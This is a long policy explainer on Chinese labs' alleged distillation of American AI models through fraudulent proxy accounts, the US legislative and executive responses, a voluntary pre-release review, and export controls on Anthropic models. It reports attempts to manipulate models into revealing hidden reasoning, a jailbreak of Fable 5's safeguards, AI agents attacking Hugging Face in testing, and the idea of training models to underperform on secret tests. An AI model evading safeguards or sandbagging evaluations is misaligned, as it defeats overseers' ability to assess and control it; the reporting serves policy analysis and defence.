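Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories instead bought access from proxy services, which resell American models through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

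Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but a programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that number within weeks. A per-account limit strict enough to stop the copying would therefore also have blocked many paying customers.

Use per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were fewer than 1,000, each made more than 3,400 exchanges on average. A provider has a better chance of noticing accounts that busy individually, but to find the rest it has to look for what they have in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made it harder to see that they were connected.

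Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is fairly good evidence of copying, since few ordinary customers would move so much work so quickly.

### The campaigns of summer and autumn

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million interactions from 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, CyberScoop reported in July. Each account averaged 1,152 interactions, or about 27 a day.

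OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record of how its models work through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from customers partly because it would help others copy the model. The operators tried to manipulate the models into reproducing the record, and did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives OpenAI's figures of 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributed the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but did not say how many of the users those people controlled or how often the attempts succeeded.

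In another report earlier in September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had passed on almost 300,000 customer requests to it through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and had also tried to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Independent researchers had also found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could no longer exploit them after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

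| Disclosure | Accused | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Not given | About 667 |
| Anthropic, on Alibaba | Alibaba | 25,000 | 28.8 million | Six weeks | 1,152 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot, for the core of the activity | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | July, mostly a two-day peak | About 4 |

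The September averages are much lower, perhaps because the operators have learned to spread their requests across more accounts. But the companies counted different things. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted one extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many others. A copier that obtains hidden reasoning may also need fewer answers, because the student model can learn more from each one. Whatever the reason, a provider that looks only for heavy users would miss an account that sends four requests.

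### Who says so, and how do they know?

Nearly all these figures come from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check this without the underlying records. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot. Michael Kratsios of the White House also didn't explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

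Anthropic also has a policy position to defend. It supports controls on chip exports and argues that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look less dependent on American technology than they are. That could be true. Its claim that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips is less convincing, because the model being copied runs on the American provider's chips. The copier needs its own chips only for other work, such as training the student model, so chip controls can slow that training without doing much to slow the questioning.

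Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. DeepSeek had told the peer reviewers of its 2025 paper on R1 that the model did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model might contain some text those models had generated.

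The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. American officials agree that the technique is legitimate in itself. They object to its use through false accounts and against the provider's terms, and the ministry's point about neutrality doesn't address that objection.

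The ministry was responding to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than directing them. The advisory adds some weight to the American companies' account because the agencies have their own intelligence sources, but it is still one government's accusation against a rival's companies.

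The agencies also claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. This is harder to accept, because nobody has published a measurement of how much the copied answers improved any Chinese model. The copied answers are a tiny part of the training data by volume. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion copied tokens would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

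The number of answers may be a poor measure of their effect, however. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that about 800,000 examples from its R1 model could greatly improve the reasoning of much smaller models, so a few million good answers, used late in training, could have a large effect. Measuring that effect would require training the same model with and without those answers, and only the laboratories have the means to do that.

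According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory also challenges DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost for V3 because the figure leaves out the true cost of distilled data. In its own paper, DeepSeek had limited the figure to the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never the model's full cost, with or without distillation.

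### Memorandum NSTM-4

On 23 April 2026, the White House science office responded to the February disclosures by sending memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The office named no company, but said that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Just Security quotes the memorandum's four commitments.

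The first is to tell American AI companies about the campaigns, including the tactics and actors involved. This could help a company recognise a network that another company or an intelligence agency has already seen. The September advisory partly fulfils this commitment, since it names firms and describes how they operate. It reports, for example, that some buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

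The second is to help companies coordinate their defences. According to the advisory, the Chinese firms spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. If each provider sees 50 suspicious accounts that share a payment method, together they may recognise a network of several hundred.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information on distillation by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, so competitors have to be careful about what they tell each other. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what the law allowed.

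The legal risk is probably small if the companies share only technical signs of an attack. A court would normally apply the "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against the benefits, and exchanging a list of fraudulent accounts harms competition very little. Agreeing on which customers to refuse or what to charge resellers would be riskier. But lawyers have to examine each exchange separately, while the copiers can replace a banned account within hours.

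The memorandum can't change antitrust law, but Washington has solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote that protection into a statute the following year. The Law Reform Institute, one of whose staff wrote the Just Security article, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. It would then like Congress to pass a "safe harbour", a provision that protects defined kinds of sharing from antitrust claims. A statement would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it. Antitrust concerns have not stopped all sharing. OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to the government.

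The third commitment is to work with industry on best practices for detecting and countering distillation. The advisory contributes here too, telling providers to look for accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately, and sudden changes in identifying data. It recommends stronger identity checks. Providers can also vary their answers, shorten the reasoning they show, or quietly send a suspected copier to a weaker model.

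Customers would find it hard to detect a mistake with these measures. A university that runs automated tests all night may look like a copier, and if its provider secretly switches it to a weaker model, the university will get wrong results without knowing why. Stricter identity checks can also make products harder to access. In April, Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies detect misuse with mixed success and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products. The advisory leaves that balance to each provider, and companies face no penalty for ignoring its advice.

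The fourth commitment is to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It is the vaguest of the commitments and the only one that could lead to penalties. The memorandum came out a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. These steps, like Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot in July, may have embarrassed the companies but didn't restrict their business.

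### A bill for voluntary standards

The AI Cyber Defense Act would extend the memorandum's work on best practices. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, presented it in October 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

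The bill would first require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, CyberScoop reported. A common definition would help smaller providers and cloud resellers, which are less likely to have specialists in the subject. The bill would also set up a roundtable of government and industry to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

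Harrigan argues that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind. He says its companies can copy American models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, save their money until the American market falters, and then spend it to take the lead. These numbers are his own judgement. The strategy would be risky for China, because a company that relies on copying may not develop the research staff it would need to overtake anyone. If Harrigan is right, a voluntary standard seems a weak response, because it might make copying more expensive but would not penalise the copier.

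### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Another bill, H.R. 8283, is about penalties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The details below come from the introduced text.

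The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's abilities without authorisation in order to train or improve another model. The queries must also bypass the owner's access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, and break terms that specifically prohibit such training. The bill joins these conditions with "and", so all of them seem necessary. A foreign company that opened an account under its real name and trained on the answers would break its contract, but its conduct probably wouldn't meet this definition.

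Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of questions, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax is largely of this kind. The bill excludes training that the owner permits.

This definition avoids calling every breach of contract theft, a claim that would be hard to defend under existing law. American copyright law requires a human author, so it offers little protection for a model's answers. Federal trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, in which a competitor studies a product to work out how it was made. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a developer would have a stronger case if the copier had used false accounts. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these points, or whether it would accept that answers sold to millions of customers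 reveal a secret.

The companies' own conduct weakens their moral case. They trained their models largely on other people's writing and art from the open internet, and many of the people who made it are suing them. Fortune (2026) described the February accusations as part of a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Under the bill, much would depend on terms the companies write themselves. A developer that added a ban on training to its terms would expand the conduct for which the government could punish a foreign competitor.

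#### The assessment and the public list

The Secretary of State would have 180 days from enactment to determine, with other agencies, which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The suppliers matter because one proxy service can work for several laboratories. The bill would not cover an American reseller, because it applies only to foreign suppliers. It also protects services that only help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression.

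The assessment would also cover any help from foreign governments, the consequences of successful attacks and the reliability of methods for detecting them. Congress would receive an unclassified report within 210 days of enactment, possibly with a classified annex, and yearly updates for three years. Officials could compare several companies' records with intelligence, which might partly answer the complaint that the evidence comes from companies with a stake in the issue. But the companies would take part voluntarily, and the State Department could not publish their confidential information without permission. The public might therefore learn who the government blamed without seeing much of the evidence.

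The State Department would publish the names of attackers in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website. The list would carry no legal penalty, but banks and customers might avoid the companies on it.

#### The Entity List vote and optional sanctions

Within the same 210 days, the committee of agencies that decides on Entity List additions would have to vote on whether to add the attackers and their suppliers. The committee already adds companies by majority vote and could still vote no, so the important change is the deadline.

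The introduced text requires a vote only on entities that officials identify in their later, routine assessments, which cover attacks after the first assessment is complete. Read literally, it would not require a vote on the entities behind the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026. If the first assessment took the full 180 days, officials would have only 30 days to find new attacks and vote on the entities responsible. BIS could still list the earlier attackers under its existing powers.

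The President could also impose IEEPA sanctions on identified attackers, but the bill doesn't require him to. Anyone who wilfully broke those sanctions could face up to twenty years in prison. Just Security defends leaving the choice to the President because he could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stopped copying. But he could also decline to act for diplomatic reasons, as the administration did when it held back DeepSeek's Entity List entry.

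American cloud companies worry about the work that penalties would create for them. If BIS listed a Chinese laboratory, they would have to check whether any customer was the laboratory or one of its affiliates. Under the bill, affiliates would include any company that the laboratory directly or indirectly owned at least half of. This would make it harder for a laboratory to hide behind a subsidiary, but it would also make the checks more laborious. Full sanctions would also disrupt payments, hosting and licences. Just Security recommends that the government reduce this disruption by issuing general licences and allowing time to end existing contracts.

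A listing would also probably not stop the copying. BIS put Z.AI, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the September advisory, Z.AI had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. A listing makes American chips harder to buy, but a listed company can still send questions to American models through a proxy. The case suggests that action against the account suppliers may do more to prevent copying, although a listing could still limit what a laboratory does with the answers.

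#### Where the bill stands

Huizenga's bill, H.R. 8283, had not become law by early December 2026. Just Security noted in spring that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The final text was nearly complete on 4 December, but there was still no confirmation that it included H.R. 8283.

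No Chinese laboratory was known to be on the Entity List for distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to list the laboratories. If the defence bill leaves H.R. 8283 out and Congress does not pass it separately, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, in a Democratic-controlled Congress. The unanimous committee vote suggests they could find support there.

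## How does the voluntary federal review of new models work?

Federal measures against distillation deal with models already on sale. Federal agencies can also test a model before its release, but only if the developer agrees. President Trump ordered this arrangement in June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

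On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The total is Anthropic's own count, but the maintainers of both programs have fixed these two flaws, which makes the examples easier to trust.

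The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, checked the claims independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

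Each of those exercises tests only one skill, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to complete control, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

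Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Anthropic planned to charge participating organisations $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so an attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. RAND's budget for a professional hacker's operation, $10,000, falls within that range.

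The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

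Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5's safeguards may have helped prevent one, or attackers may need time to learn to use a new model. But if a competitor can sell a similar model so soon, withholding a model delays the spread of its capabilities only briefly.

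Anthropic wanted to use that delay to fix software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

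A private company was therefore deciding for itself which banks and software makers could prepare first, although it was in talks with US officials about the model. On 2 June it widened access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. In October it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

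### From a proposed requirement to a voluntary order

The administration first considered a stricter policy than the order Trump signed. On 4 May, the New York Times reported that officials were discussing whether to require government oversight of models before release, according to Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that others in the government wanted to see new models first but not block them. A White House official called talk of possible orders "speculation".

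By the third week of May the administration had a draft, which it shared with companies. News reports differed on whether developers would hand over their models "at least" or "up to" 90 days before release. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the leaked text shows that participation was voluntary. The draft already contained a clause ruling out any licensing requirement.

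The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on their way. David Sacks, formerly the President's chief adviser on AI, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

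The industry and the President's supporters were each divided. OpenAI reportedly backed the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Days before the planned ceremony, Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 like-minded figures urged the President to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony. Mondaq describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as the most significant change and as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The revised order kept the clause against licensing, which hadn't reassured opponents in May, perhaps because a later order can replace this one and Congress can legislate.

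### From submission to release

Developers can decline to take part at any stage of the review. The full text of Order 14409 is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

A developer that has nearly finished a model with strong programming skills, for example, may ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. If the developer doesn't ask, the order gives officials no way to make it submit the model.

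The agencies test the model's hacking ability with a benchmark, a set of tests whose contents and pass mark are classified. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for creating it, in consultation with other offices. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn the result without learning how they reached it.

The NSA director makes the final decision after consulting the President's cyber and science advisers and the director of CISA. Read literally, the order lets the NSA director set the threshold. Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), interprets this power as including decisions on individual models. The two powers are similar in practice because whoever sets the threshold largely determines which models meet it.

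If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", not before the public release, as many news reports said. If the developer planned to give those partners two months with the model before launch, the government could start testing about three months before the public got it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that 30 days is a maximum and not a waiting period, so the company doesn't have to hold the model back until officials have finished.

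The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The aim, similar to Project Glasswing's, is for early users to strengthen critical infrastructure, but officials now have a say in who those users are. The order also directs CISA to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

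The order contains no procedure for a model that does alarmingly well on the tests. Officials could ask the developer to add safeguards or postpone the launch, and the developer could refuse. They can't use the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also doesn't cover updated versions of a model, though the improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May suggests that a test result can soon be out of date.

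### What the agencies have done so far

Some testing was under way before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let what is now CAISI examine their models, and the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

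The new order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but did not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, The Next Web reported. On 4 August officials showed the final version to invited companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia.

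Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an earlier article from August, reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The framework excludes open models. During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit who could use it, and log everyone who did. Several parts of the administration would take part.

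Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets the agencies test something close to what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems before the planned launch.

In September, people familiar with the process told Axios that basic questions were still open, including how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. One of them said that officials more or less expected companies to recognize when they had made a frontier model. That is strange, because agencies are supposed to determine the threshold with classified tests. However, the account comes from one unnamed source, and the tests may have become more settled since.

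It is also unclear how many companies have used the framework. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part, but a company can take part without submitting a model. The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By early December 2026, there was no public record of the review delaying or changing a model. The review may still have had an effect, because a developer could have fixed a problem after a classified test without disclosing it.

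### The case for and against the design

Supporters like the review because agencies could set it up quickly, while a statute might have taken years, and because companies have reasons to cooperate. Developers that take part get their models tested by people who know how foreign hackers operate, and can do their own safety testing in the same month. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include AI developers, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach" that puts critical infrastructure first, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

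Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, add that officials will seek access to powerful models anyway, and that without a settled process they would do so privately, on terms that vary from case to case. If a serious AI-assisted attack followed, they say, the government would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreact. This is a good reason to have a procedure, but a weaker reason to have one that outsiders can't read.

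Agencies also need enough staff to do the testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If the government had tested each for 90 days, it would have had about six under review at any time, compared with about two if it had tested each for 30 days. The shorter period makes the review more manageable but gives testers less time to find flaws that take weeks to discover.

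Opponents of regulation think even a voluntary review goes too far. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the framework is a "de facto licensing regime". Companies can refuse to take part without penalty, but one person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

OpenAI thinks the voluntary review doesn't go far enough. On the day Trump signed the executive order, the company called for independent audits and mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI might also benefit commercially, because large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. Still, voluntary review has a real weakness, since the developer most likely to skip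 it is one that expects an unwelcome result. The White House accord of September 2026 and several bills for mandatory review are partly a response to this problem.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping the tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and the questions might reveal which methods of attack the NSA considers important. These reasons apply less to the rest of the framework. The government could publish who reviews a model, how long each stage takes and how a company can object to a decision without revealing the tests. Cooley notes that the European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems.

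Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Companies that weren't at the August meeting may also be reluctant to join a scheme whose terms they have never seen.

The choice of the NSA is also open to criticism. Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has expertise that civilian agencies lack, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it could use a model that finds unknown flaws for attack as well as defence. The order requires conditions on how the government uses a submitted model. Since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether those conditions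 would stop the agency from keeping a flaw secret for use in its own operations.

Choosing which trusted partners get early access gives officials another kind of influence. A bank that can check its systems with a new model a month before everyone else is safer than a competitor that can't, and a security company could use the time to improve its products. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

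The government could also use its discretion to punish a company, for example by rejecting the partners it proposes or making its review difficult. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the concern is plausible because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and ten days after the order it used an export-control letter to make the company suspend access to an advanced model. That letter relied on a separate legal power, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate must still consider that officials who learn about a model in a voluntary review may have other powers to compel the company.

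### What the review can do about foreign and criminal users

The review helps against criminals mainly by giving defenders more time. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the software that runs water utilities. If trusted partners find the flaw first and the utilities install a fix, a criminal who later gets past the model's safeguards will gain less. The tests could also lead a developer to strengthen those safeguards before it sells access to millions of people.

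A few weeks may not be enough. Anthropic warned in April that defending the world's software might take years, even using Mythos Preview. Finding flaws can be much faster than fixing them, because somebody has to write each repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on machines that may be old or neglected. So the order also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order didn't provide new money for this, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested any for fiscal 2027.

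The review does little to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. The order doesn't require developers to protect their model weights, even if they take part in the review. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing and technical help, which companies could turn down.

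Submitting a model can create a new risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding data on cyber threats and sensitive details about models could become a target. The framework's access logs and secure storage should reduce this risk, but the government has lost closely guarded hacking tools before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that researchers widely attributed to the NSA, and other attackers soon used them.

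Distillation mostly begins after the review is over. The classified tests measure hacking ability, so they don't necessarily show how easily a competitor could copy the model by training on its answers. Since competitors can switch to copying a new model within a day, as MiniMax did, a review that delayed a launch by a month would delay the copying by about a month.

The framework also leaves out Chinese developers, who have no reason to seek Washington's approval. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open models. The framework excludes all other open-weight models too, including American ones, even though testing before release is most useful for open models because developers can't withdraw them afterwards.

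The framework's timing also limits it. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before it is ready for customers, when theft or the developer's own mistakes can cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, but the final framework still included no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

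## Can export-control law decide who may use a model?

Developers can decline the voluntary review, and the June executive order rules out using the review to create a licensing requirement. Export-control law already contains a licensing requirement, with penalties for violations. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used that law to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The National Law Review called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The ban lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

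### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had reason to take the finding seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

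At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick didn't explain why it was necessary. A customer's lawsuit later claimed that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

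Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that evening, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

The shutdown also hurt people working to make software safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions. At the G7 summit that month, French President Macron warned that an American ability to "turn off the switch" would damage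 both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

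He withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5, although the law no longer required a licence for any of them.

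### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government did not publish its reasons, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous officials and from David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, summarises Sacks's account. He says a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials then turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

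Two days after the first letter, a senior official similarly complained that Anthropic's handling of the concerns had damaged the government's trust in the company (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).
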